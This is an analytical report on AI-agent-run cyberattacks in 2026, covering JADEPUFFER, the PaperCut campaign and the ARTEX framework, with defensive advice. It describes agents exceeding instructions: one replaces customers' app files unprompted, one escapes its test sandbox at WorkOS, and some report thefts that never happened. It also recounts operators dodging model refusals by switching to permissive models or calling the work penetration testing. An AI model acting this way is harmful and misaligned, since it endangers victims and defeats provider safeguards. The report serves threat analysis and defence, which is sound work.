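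PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, works more like an agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the malware sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, receives the next tap or swipe, and carries it out. ESET, the security company that discovered PROMPTSPY, found that it used this loop to keep itself open in the phone's list of recent apps. Google thinks the operator could give it other goals. The company found no apps containing the malware in its Play store and gave no count of infected phones.

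The same Google report describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing servers, but the attacker still needs a valid password. Several prominent criminal groups planned to use it on a large scale. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, and no harm has been confirmed.

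Google's evidence is mainly the style of the exploit code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the programming. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. It adds that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, and that language models spot such contradictions better than conventional scanners do. Whether or not a model found the flaw, Google described an AI-written exploit, not an intrusion run by an agent.

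### Credential theft in under six hours

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a more autonomous operation in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably seeking money, had broken into an organisation's cloud account and used it to run a team of agents. In less than six hours, Help Net Security reports, the attacker planned, built and completed a campaign to steal other organisations' login details, compromising thousands of credentials.

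A person supplied the prompt and the agents' instructions. The agents then managed the scanning, fixed faults and changed network addresses without further help, so the harvesting stage was unattended. Because they ran in the victim's cloud, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business. The theft of credentials is confirmed, but the credentials bring in no money until somebody uses or sells them.

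Google also found an exposed server running a framework called "Recon", which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The server contained instruction and memory files for agents, and its operator soon turned it into a dashboard for checking and sorting the secrets. The files suggest that agents helped run the collection, but they don't show how many of the secrets the agents stole themselves.

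### JADEPUFFER, ransomware run by an agent

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from end to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, then attacked its real target, a separate production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and began deleting whole databases.

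The evidence that an agent ran this intrusion is strong. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining the attacker's reason for each step. When a login failed, the attacker worked out a likely cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on "planted" text that made sense only to something that could read. The word "planted" and a reference to a "jail" suggest that the first server was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig recorded so much.

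The claim that the model had run everything was less well supported. Five days after the announcement, Clark clarified that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Someone had also obtained login details for the database, the main target, in an earlier compromise and supplied them to the agent. The agent still ran several stages unattended.

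The agent also mishandled the extortion. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in programming documentation, but it is also a working wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had copied it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

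Clark argues that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. The case supports this for destruction, since the agent did severe damage with old, familiar techniques. It is much weaker evidence for extortion, where the criminal must be able to return the data and collect the money.

### 460 targets and no break-in by the agents

Another operator's agent exposed its whole working environment to the internet by starting a file server in its home directory. This led Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to the operation, and its researchers could read the operator's settings and the instructions he had given his models. Breached.Company (2026) describes the operator as based in China.

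The operator connected DeepSeek's model to Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose agent program. The agent looked for weaknesses in exposed systems, downloaded published exploits and tried them. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent tried to break into more than 460 targets, some of which it chose itself, and got into none. The operator himself broke into the three confirmed victims' systems through a flaw in Citrix network equipment.

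If the targets were similar, no successes in 460 attempts would put the agent's true success rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. Attacks could still be profitable at a rate just under that if each attempt cost almost nothing, unless the agent failed for the same reason every time.

The choice of model may explain part of the failure. The operator had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used neither for the attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some of his requests and that it had disabled a linked account. Unit 42 thinks he probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. Safeguards on the other models didn't stop him from attacking, but they may have left him with a less capable agent. GTG-1002, which had a stronger model and kept people involved in every important decision, got into several organisations although it had less than a tenth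 as many targets.

### The PaperCut campaign

On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, released emergency fixes for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, an attacker began using AI to develop an exploit in a private test environment. According to SC Media, the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. The attacker later deployed hundreds of agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software.

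The main attack began on 1 September. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, recorded break-ins at 11 organisations in 26 seconds and at 78 within the first hour. At eight of them, the attacker obtained domain administrator rights, which give control over a whole Windows network. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the campaign eventually compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries, 204 of them in education. The CyberSec Guru's *The AI swarm that breached 440 PaperCut servers worldwide* puts the number of organisations at 395 and describes the operator as Russian-speaking.

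The 26 seconds are less remarkable than they sound, because once someone has written a working exploit, an ordinary script can use it against hundreds of servers in a minute. The agents probably made more difference by shortening the time needed to write and test the exploit, and by keeping the campaign going afterwards. On the first afternoon, for example, the system found and fixed a bug in its own software, shortly after a firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare had stopped it at one target.

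*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by a second company, Blackpoint Cyber, draws on files that the operator had left exposed, including the agents' notes on finished work, obstacles and new ideas. The notes also record interruptions by the user, so a person was following the work and sometimes stepped in. But that person couldn't have approved 11 break-ins separately in 26 seconds, so the mass exploitation ran unattended, even though somebody was supervising the rest of the campaign.

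The PaperCut case is one of the best supported because GreyNoise and Blackpoint worked from different evidence. Google was more cautious and described the use of AI as likely, according to TechRadar. The case also has far more confirmed victims than the Unit 42 case, although the two operators attacked on a similar scale and both used DeepSeek models. The most likely reason is that the PaperCut attacker had a new flaw and tested the exploit before launching it, while the other operator's agent tried published exploits on whatever it found.

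### Schools and an extortion in under ten hours

Sometimes investigators have only the traces on a victim's network. In September 2026, a criminal using ransomware called 3AM broke into a group of schools in the UK, then linked the group's separate networks to reach more of them. Baciu argues in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person and a model shared the work. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. But new tasks took several minutes to start, which fits a person reading the results and deciding what to do next.

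Baciu works for Bitdefender and thanks Zugec, the critic of Anthropic's report, for his help. Baciu acknowledges that the researchers had no access to the attacker's computer, so they couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands from a chatbot and pasting the results back. The case would count as advice if a person did this and as directed execution if an automatic loop did, but the victim's records would look much the same either way.

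Some of the evidence from another September case comes from the attacker. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion at a company in which the attacker got in through a public web service, searched the company's code for passwords, took control of its main administrator accounts and then ran AI models at the company's expense. One of the few things that stopped the attacker was a rule against unapproved changes to the company's code, which blocked an attempt to plant backdoors. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks, according to OODA Loop.

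During the ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used leading AI models and specialised attack frameworks, but had reason to exaggerate, because a frightened victim may pay sooner. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that researchers also found files that passed information from one session to the next and signs of several agents working in parallel. This evidence makes it likely that the attacker used agents, but it doesn't show how often a person directed them.

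Kaspersky, another security company, found attackers using the free framework CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers established themselves within two minutes but took three to four days to gain control of the network, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. The delay could mean the agents were waiting for instructions or kept failing, so these times alone aren't enough to assign a grade of autonomy.

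### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google reported on exploit_agent, the framework that analyzed newly released patches and attacked the flaws they fixed. Google found it on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion. Some of the scripts removed other hackers' backdoors. A comment in Russian described the model keys as being for a "pilot", and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Help Net Security.

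NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't establish that the framework stole the data beside it. Google also didn't give a number of victims or name the operator. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* adds that Russian comments are not reliable evidence of where an operator comes from. The framework had also been examining the code of a WordPress plugin, but this doesn't prove that it broke into any site using that plugin.

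Google has good evidence that the framework could launch attacks without a person, but no public evidence shows how often the attacks succeeded. The flaws weren't zero-days, so a site that installed updates quickly would have been much safer.

Google's investigators also saw attackers using free frameworks in other live intrusions. Besides ARTEX, they named CAIRN and a modified version of PentAGI. Attackers used CAIRN against targets including the US aerospace sector, and one attacker used the modified PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Google found these frameworks fast but noisy, and their recognisable traffic makes them easier to detect.

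### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. Two months later, it announced its discovery of exploit_agent in a post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* described exploit_agent as the first fully automated attack.

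Google's two findings are compatible because exploit_agent ran only some stages of an intrusion without a person. Coin Insider notes that the November report distinguished such cases from attacks autonomous at every stage. OKDIARIO reports that Google expected attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, which would be between mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027.

The table grades each intrusion by what people are known to have done.

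| Case | The human's part | Confirmed result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets and approved each major step | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Supervised operation |
| Six-hour credential theft | Wrote the agents' instructions | Thousands of compromised credentials | Unattended stage |
| JADEPUFFER | Chose the victim, set up servers and supplied login details | Encrypted and deleted data, with no known payment | Unattended stages |
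| Hermes Agent | Set up the agent and broke into three victims by hand | No break-ins by the agent | Unattended stage, unsuccessful |
| PaperCut | Followed the work and sometimes interrupted | At least 440 compromised servers | Unattended stage |
| 3AM | Probably chose each task | Break-ins at UK schools | Advice or directed execution |
| Ten-hour breach | Unclear | Control of one company's main administrator accounts | Probably an unattended stage |
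| CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | Control of a school network | Unclear |
| exploit_agent | Set up the framework | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to its exploits | Unattended stage |

None of these operations was unattended. Sysdig could describe JADEPUFFER as running from end to end because it counted from the first command on a victim's machine. That description would not hold if the count began with the choice of victim. The distinction may matter little to victims, who have to respond just as quickly in either case.

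The presence of a human matters more for scale, but it is a poor guide even there, because a campaign can involve people without needing more of their attention for each new victim. If GTG-1002's operators made four to six decisions for each of 30 targets, they made 120 to 180 in total, and twice as many targets would have required about twice as many decisions. In the PaperCut campaign, one decision to launch was enough to start attacks on hundreds of organisations.

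## ARTEX: one free attack framework, many operators

The GTG-1002, JADEPUFFER and PaperCut operations differed in their software, models and targets, so it is hard to tell how much of each result came from the tool rather than the operator. ARTEX allows a better comparison because a lone thief, a group in Cambodia and several Chinese and North Korean state groups all used this same free program between late July and early December 2026.

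That makes ARTEX the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on many actors, because many operators came to use the same tool through ordinary events rather than a researcher's design. The experiment is imperfect because the operators chose ARTEX themselves, and investigators know only about those they caught.

### From release to the FBI alert

A Chinese security engineer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a tool meant for authorised penetration testing, on GitHub on 26 July 2026. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The FBI says the abuse began no later than August, and Google's investigators had seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

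On 7 October, CrowdStrike reported that somebody had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. ARTEX's author denied any part in the attacks and took the code down the next day. By then, thousands of people already had it, because other users had made more than 12,000 forks, which are copies that their owners can change and share. The number of attackers can't be inferred from the number of forks, since making one takes a single click and many people never run theirs.

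Translated and renamed versions kept circulating. By 24 November, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Earlier that month, the Chinese security company ThreatBook had claimed ownership of ARTEX and started selling a commercial edition, ARTEX Pro. ThreatBook said one of its engineers had started the program as a personal project, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Microsoft has not linked ThreatBook to any attack.

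The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, 110 days after the release. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the alert listed targets in ten sectors, including banks, hospitals and law firms, and warned that even small groups could now run several campaigns at once.

### How ARTEX works

The operator enters a target and a goal. A model then breaks the goal into objectives that the agents can check, such as getting into a particular server. ARTEX stores what the agents learn in two linked records, which *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* calls the asset graph and the exploration graph. The asset graph maps the target's domains, servers and services. The exploration graph lists the goals, the steps the agents have tried and the weaknesses they have found.

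A planner agent reads these records and issues a short instruction. A worker agent carries it out with ordinary testing tools and adds the result to the records. If a worker finds a forgotten login page for suppliers, for example, the planner can send another worker to test it. The cycle repeats until the agents meet the objective or reach a set limit, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's analysis. A reporting agent then writes up the steps so that a person can reproduce them.

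The shared records keep the workers from repeating one another's work but can also spread mistakes. If a worker records a theft that never happened, the planner may treat that objective as finished. This could partly explain why the cryptocurrency operator's agents reported successes while the operator's wallet stayed empty.

ARTEX also has a dashboard where the operator can watch the agents and intervene (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). An operation's grade of autonomy therefore depends on its operator, who may correct the agents every few minutes or leave them alone for a week.

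### Why operators chose cheap Chinese models

ARTEX can use almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models on the servers that investigators have examined. The FBI says this is because the models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no noticeable safeguards when an operator presents the work as penetration testing. Price matters more than usual because ARTEX's planner repeatedly rereads a growing record.

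On one of the ten exposed consoles that Check Point studied, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused some of the work, so the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models, IT-Online reports. The refusals deprived the operator of a strong model but didn't end the operation. ARTEX can also make such a switch by itself when an account runs out of quota. Microsoft warns that no single provider's safeguards can therefore restrain ARTEX, and that no single provider can see all of its activity, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

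Familiarity may explain some of the preference too. ARTEX came with a Chinese-language interface, and most of the operators investigators have described seem to speak Chinese. They might have picked Chinese models even if the American ones had been just as cheap and compliant.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went much further and told CNBC, wrongly, that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models. Three of Check Point's ten consoles had American models set up, and the attacker in South Korea used Claude and Grok as well as Chinese models.

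### The operators compared

| Operator | Known human part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, probably in China | Wrote the agents' instructions, ran several models and looked for buyers | Stole data on tens of thousands of bank customers |
| Vapor Panda, linked to China | Supplied old stolen files and gave orders during intrusions | Confirmed activity inside nine organisations |
| Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Unclear | Privileged access at "many" organisations, with no number given |
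| Storm-3358, seeking money | Unclear | Attacks on banks and other financial firms |
| Certificate thief | Set the goal and asked about progress | Three certificates that passed every check |
| Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Unclear | Adopted ARTEX |

### An individual against South Korea's banks

The attacks on South Korean financial firms ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried them out, and has moderate confidence that this person speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker had left folders open on two servers, where CrowdStrike found Claude Code session histories and a prompt that included a username and a city in Guangdong province (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

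These files show that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services, but also wrote Chinese-language instructions for how a model should conduct the tests and ran extra sessions on other models. To sell the data, the attacker asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups that trade in such data.

Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000. KB Kookmin and Hana reported only 119 and 89, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. These four banks account for nearly all of the 67,000 people in the FBI's total. Two other banks noticed attempts but confirmed no leak. The damage was small by Korean standards, since a breach at the retailer Coupang had affected 33 million people the year before.

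The number of banks is more striking than the amount of data. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told the newspaper that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks across so much of the financial sector. He also cautioned that using a Chinese-language tool doesn't prove the attacker is Chinese, because anyone can download it. CrowdStrike relies on the attacker's own files, which are better evidence, though a careful criminal could plant a false username.

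### Vapor Panda

Vapor Panda is an espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, it used one ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and 19 US organisations in industries such as defence and semiconductors.

CrowdStrike counted at least 200 targets in this campaign. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of them, or 70%, were compromised, but The Vanguard USA (2026) explains that this figure combines confirmed break-ins with cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had worked. At nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did once inside, such as installing a backdoor (a hidden way to return).

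The true number of serious intrusions is probably between nine and 140. Nine may be too low, because CrowdStrike sees most on machines that run its own software, and Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without that software. But 140 would mean a 70% success rate, which would be remarkable for a list of more than 200 organisations that includes foreign ministries. That figure may also include brief or shallow access that the group never used.

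People gave the agents orders and supplied material that the agents could not have found on the target's website. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered contain orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction", to extract administrators' passwords and list which machines had security software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing login keys for the mail server. The keys apparently still worked, and the agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email. It found settings for the internal network in one user's sent mail and got into that network by combining them with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* quotes CrowdStrike's account of this attack.

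CrowdStrike didn't name the Greek victim. Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority, has confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* infers that the two incidents are the same, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

People supervised this operation, but its scale would have been difficult to reach by hand. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The increase in useful work is smaller than those figures suggest, because agents try many variations of things that fail. In its written report, CrowdStrike concluded more cautiously that the agents "likely" let a single operator handle more targets at once, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing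 Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Several people could also have been operating one ARTEX installation.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers. Customers of its Cloud Backup service had given the backup program access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft believes Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, obtained the program's credentials and used them to try to get into the customers' accounts. With these credentials, the group didn't need any customer's password.

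Most reports repeat the figure of 2,250 customer accounts, or "tenants", but they differ on whether the attackers gained access to them. Microsoft's post describes attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), CyberScoop quoted the company as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" them. Accounts of the FBI's alert also differ. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) says the alert refers to attempted sign-ins, while Infosecurity Magazine says the compromise enabled access to all of those customers.

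The number of successful break-ins is not public. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. It also said that a successful sign-in doesn't always mean the intruder took data. ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had tampered with the backups themselves.

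Some reports also merge the ConnectWise attack with a separate password-guessing attack. Between 10 and 14 October, machines linked to Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. They failed more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures a minute, and Microsoft saw no successful attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). At the peak rate, that many failures would take about 52 minutes, so the group kept up that speed for only a small part of the five days. A simple script can guess passwords just as fast, so this part of the campaign provides little evidence about AI.

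The role of Storm-0940's operators is harder to assess than that of Vapor Panda's. Microsoft's description of ARTEX as needing little human interaction is about the program's design and doesn't show what people did in this campaign. Somebody chose ConnectWise, which was probably the most valuable decision in the operation because one set of credentials opened a route to thousands of companies.

### The other named groups

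Microsoft has tracked Storm-3358 using ARTEX against banks and other financial firms since October. The Register places the group in Cambodia, while Infosecurity Magazine lists it among Chinese groups. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, a set of briefings from an incident-response company, attributes the attacks on South Korean financial firms to Storm-3358, but CrowdStrike attributes them to an individual in China. Both could be right if that person works with the group, but nobody has published evidence of a link.

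On 25 November, Microsoft added four state-backed groups to the list of ARTEX users: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. It found that they had added ARTEX to their tools, which is evidence of adoption but not of success. Salt Typhoon didn't need ARTEX to break into networks. By December 2024 it had breached at least eight US telecom companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

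India's national cyber response team has warned of another user, Crafty Falcon, which attacks financial and cryptocurrency firms. Counting these names doesn't give the number of users, because each company invents its own names and two of them may refer to the same people. But Microsoft alone lists six groups, and CrowdStrike treats both the individual in China and Vapor Panda as separate from Storm-0940. ARTEX therefore has many independent operators, though their exact number is unknown.

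ARTEX may have more victims than those in the named campaigns. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that the European Commission shut down two staff applications after an attack with ARTEX. In December, unnamed US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were "most likely" responsible for intrusions into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Freedom Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026), which quotes that report, adds that officials believe the hackers used ARTEX. Neither the attribution nor the extent of the damage was settled.

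### An operator who mostly waited

People did much less in the exposed consoles that Check Point describes. One operator wanted the digital certificates that allow an app to run on an iPhone, probably to resell them. For about two weeks, two ARTEX consoles attacked ten unofficial shops that sign apps with such certificates. The operator mainly asked things like "What's the progress?" and "Which one is closest to the goal?"

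The agents searched the shops' systems for the certificates and tested whether each one still worked. They obtained more than 300, of which three passed every check. This is a better result than the cryptocurrency operator's, perhaps because success was easier to verify. An agent can get a clear answer about a certificate in a few seconds, but it has to look in the right wallet to know whether it has stolen any money.

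The cryptocurrency agents carried out one impressive attack. While looking into a wallet service, an agent found cloud keys that let it alter the app files that customers downloaded. It worked out that it could attack the customers this way and replaced a file, although nobody had told it to. Somebody later restored the original, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

### Familiar methods and neglected systems

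Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing techniques. Its tools guess weak passwords, exploit flaws in websites and read keys that people have left in files. In the incidents the UK's NCSC had handled since September, attackers used weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years, rather than new flaws or even known ones that owners had failed to patch, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*. Typical examples are default passwords, leaked keys and badly configured cloud services.

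If the NCSC is right, fast patching would have prevented few of these incidents, because patches don't remove passwords left in public files. Fast patching would have helped much more against exploit_agent.

The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding supplier portals, old services, tools for sales staff and other systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones. The South Korean attacks fit this description. At one bank the intruder entered through a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and at another through a system that supported employees' mobile work. The banks' core systems weren't involved.

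ARTEX was also involved in an accidental breach at WorkOS, a company that provides login software. A researcher was using it for security tests when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales tool. The tool ran on an old platform, was open to the internet and accepted a predictable password meant for developers. WorkOS didn't promptly notice that the agent had stolen data, which the researcher deleted.

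Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems thinks this kind of obscurity no longer protects anyone. Like Zhuo and colleagues, he expects cheap agents to reach systems that attackers used to ignore. He argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents have time to go through every forgotten web address and old version of a site.

The ARTEX cases support only part of that prediction. The neglected systems mostly belonged to banks, ministries and software suppliers, which were already attractive targets. Agents seem to have made attackers more thorough with these organisations. The operators Check Point described also went after small gambling sites and signing shops, but those had money or certificates worth stealing. There is less evidence so far of attackers turning to organisations they would previously have ignored.

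### Speed at the expense of stealth

ARTEX does little to avoid detection. Several workers try different approaches at once, repeat failed attempts with small changes, and send more agents as soon as one gets in. The target sees sudden bursts of varied requests. Google's analysts wrote that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC used almost the same words.

Attackers can change their network addresses, so blocking a list of known ones doesn't help much. Their behaviour is harder to disguise, but defenders who notice an attack may still be too slow to stop it. In one of Google's cases, attackers using a framework of this kind went from a single compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour.

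Some organisations also fail to notice heavy traffic, which gives an attacker away only if somebody is looking at the right logs. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions a case at the security company Barracuda in which an intruder started with an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

The lack of stealth may also be temporary. It is partly a default setting, and Vapor Panda's operator was already working around it by steering the agents towards machines without CrowdStrike's software. The NCSC expects that developers may make future frameworks harder to detect. In the autumn, Google forecast stealthier attacks with no human involvement within three to six months.

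### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC's advice on these frameworks, published on 24 November, asks organisations to find out which of their systems are reachable from the internet, close off as many as they can, and fix the weaknesses in the rest. Detailed logs should help staff recognise an attack by agents, and error messages shown to outsiders shouldn't contain anything an agent could use to plan its next step. Other measures slow agents down, such as tests that block automated visitors and limits on how many requests or new accounts one user can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

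The agency also recommends traps, such as false passwords placed where no legitimate user would look. These are particularly well suited for use against ARTEX because its agents interact with nearly everything they find. Microsoft reports that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems, and also suggests giving agents fake evidence of success so that they stop. This exploits the same weakness that left the cryptocurrency operator with nothing, although a person checking the results could tell the agents to continue.

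Most of this is long-standing advice. The NCSC thinks defensive agents will eventually be the best answer to attacking agents but will take time to develop, so organisations should get the basics right first.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had explained part of the delay in September. Attackers can let an agent try anything, since they lose little if it breaks the victim's systems, but defenders have to keep those systems running. An agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records or a bank's payments could do as much damage as an intruder. Chismon therefore sees the obstacle as mainly organisational rather than technical, and he called it an "inconvenient truth" that defence might struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

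He proposes estimating how risky each defensive action is and automating the safest ones, starting with those that only advise a person. Defenders would also need ways to prove that an action is safe. For instance, before closing a network route, an agent would have to show that no customer uses it.

The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues support Chismon's argument, because the defending agents won mainly by making the servers unreachable. But advice alone won't stop an intrusion that takes 15 minutes. Some actions go beyond advice and are still easy to reverse, such as suspending one cloud key that suddenly starts signing in to hundreds of accounts. Microsoft recommends its own product for interrupting attacks automatically, so it has a commercial reason to think automatic interruption is safe enough.

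### Spread, skill and the withdrawal

Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks, and in four months it had reached criminals and the state-backed groups of two countries. These operators didn't need to know or trust one another, or to buy anything from a common supplier. In the formula from Murray and colleagues, ARTEX clearly raised A, the number of attempts each actor makes. It is harder to show that ARTEX raised N, the number of actors, because most of the named groups were breaking into networks before it existed. Meyers described Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that could now attack hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

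The FBI's claim that ARTEX works for people with minimal expertise is therefore still hard to confirm. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the recent activity a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. Among the cases that investigators have described in detail, the attacker in South Korea is the best candidate for an unskilled operator. This person was careless, leaving servers open and putting personal details into a prompt, but not necessarily unskilled. They could run several models and write instructions for penetration testing, so they weren't a complete beginner.

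A person of limited skill could also attack on a large scale without ARTEX. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, months before its release, an attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Arete, summarising Amazon's research, describes someone who was good at automation but poor at developing exploits and who had trouble wherever owners had installed updates. The attacker got in through weak passwords and used AI to write the necessary scripts, a step that ARTEX users can skip.

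The data and credentials that operators already had seem to have mattered a great deal. Vapor Panda had old keys and leaked email, and Storm-0940 had a supplier's credentials. The cryptocurrency operator set agents on hundreds of targets and made no money. The South Korean attacker is an exception and, as far as anyone knows, got into several financial firms without such a head start. There are too few cases to measure the effect, but they suggest that ARTEX gives the largest advantage to groups that already have stolen data and know what they want.

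Withdrawing the code on 8 October didn't stop the attacks. Storm-0940 began guessing passwords two days later, Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the withdrawal, and Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November. The withdrawal may still have slowed the spread a little, but nobody knows how many people would have downloaded the original if it had stayed up. The publicity that led to the withdrawal also showed other criminals that the tool worked.

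Withdrawing ARTEX earlier might have done more, but its author acted only after 74 days, by which time users had forked it thousands of times. Attackers who couldn't get ARTEX could also have used CAIRN, PentAGI, HexStrike or CyberStrikeAI. Companies that sell access to models have more control than ARTEX's author, because the program needs a model to work and they can close an account at any time. They would have to act together, though, because an operator cut off by one provider can move to another within minutes. Operators can also run an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.

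## Case reports of operations built on false identities

ARTEX's agents mostly deal with machines, but an operator who has to convince a recruiter, a finance director or a newspaper editor also needs a false identity.

### What a false identity has to pass

An employer or a cryptocurrency exchange usually asks for identity documents and may also want a live video call. The false identity then has to remain convincing in conversation, sometimes for months. Anyone with doubts can also check the accounts' history, such as their age and past posts.

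AI helps most with conversation. A language model can write fluent messages in a language the operator barely speaks, and the trials on volunteers suggest such messages work. Software can also swap a face or change a voice during a call, but it leaves faults that a careful interviewer may notice.

Operators often don't need AI to create documents and histories because they can get real ones. In August 2025, an investigator using the name ZachXBT exposed five North Korean workers with more than 30 false identities between them. Cryptonews' *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates* reports that one worker's device contained expense records for buying US Social Security numbers and professional accounts.

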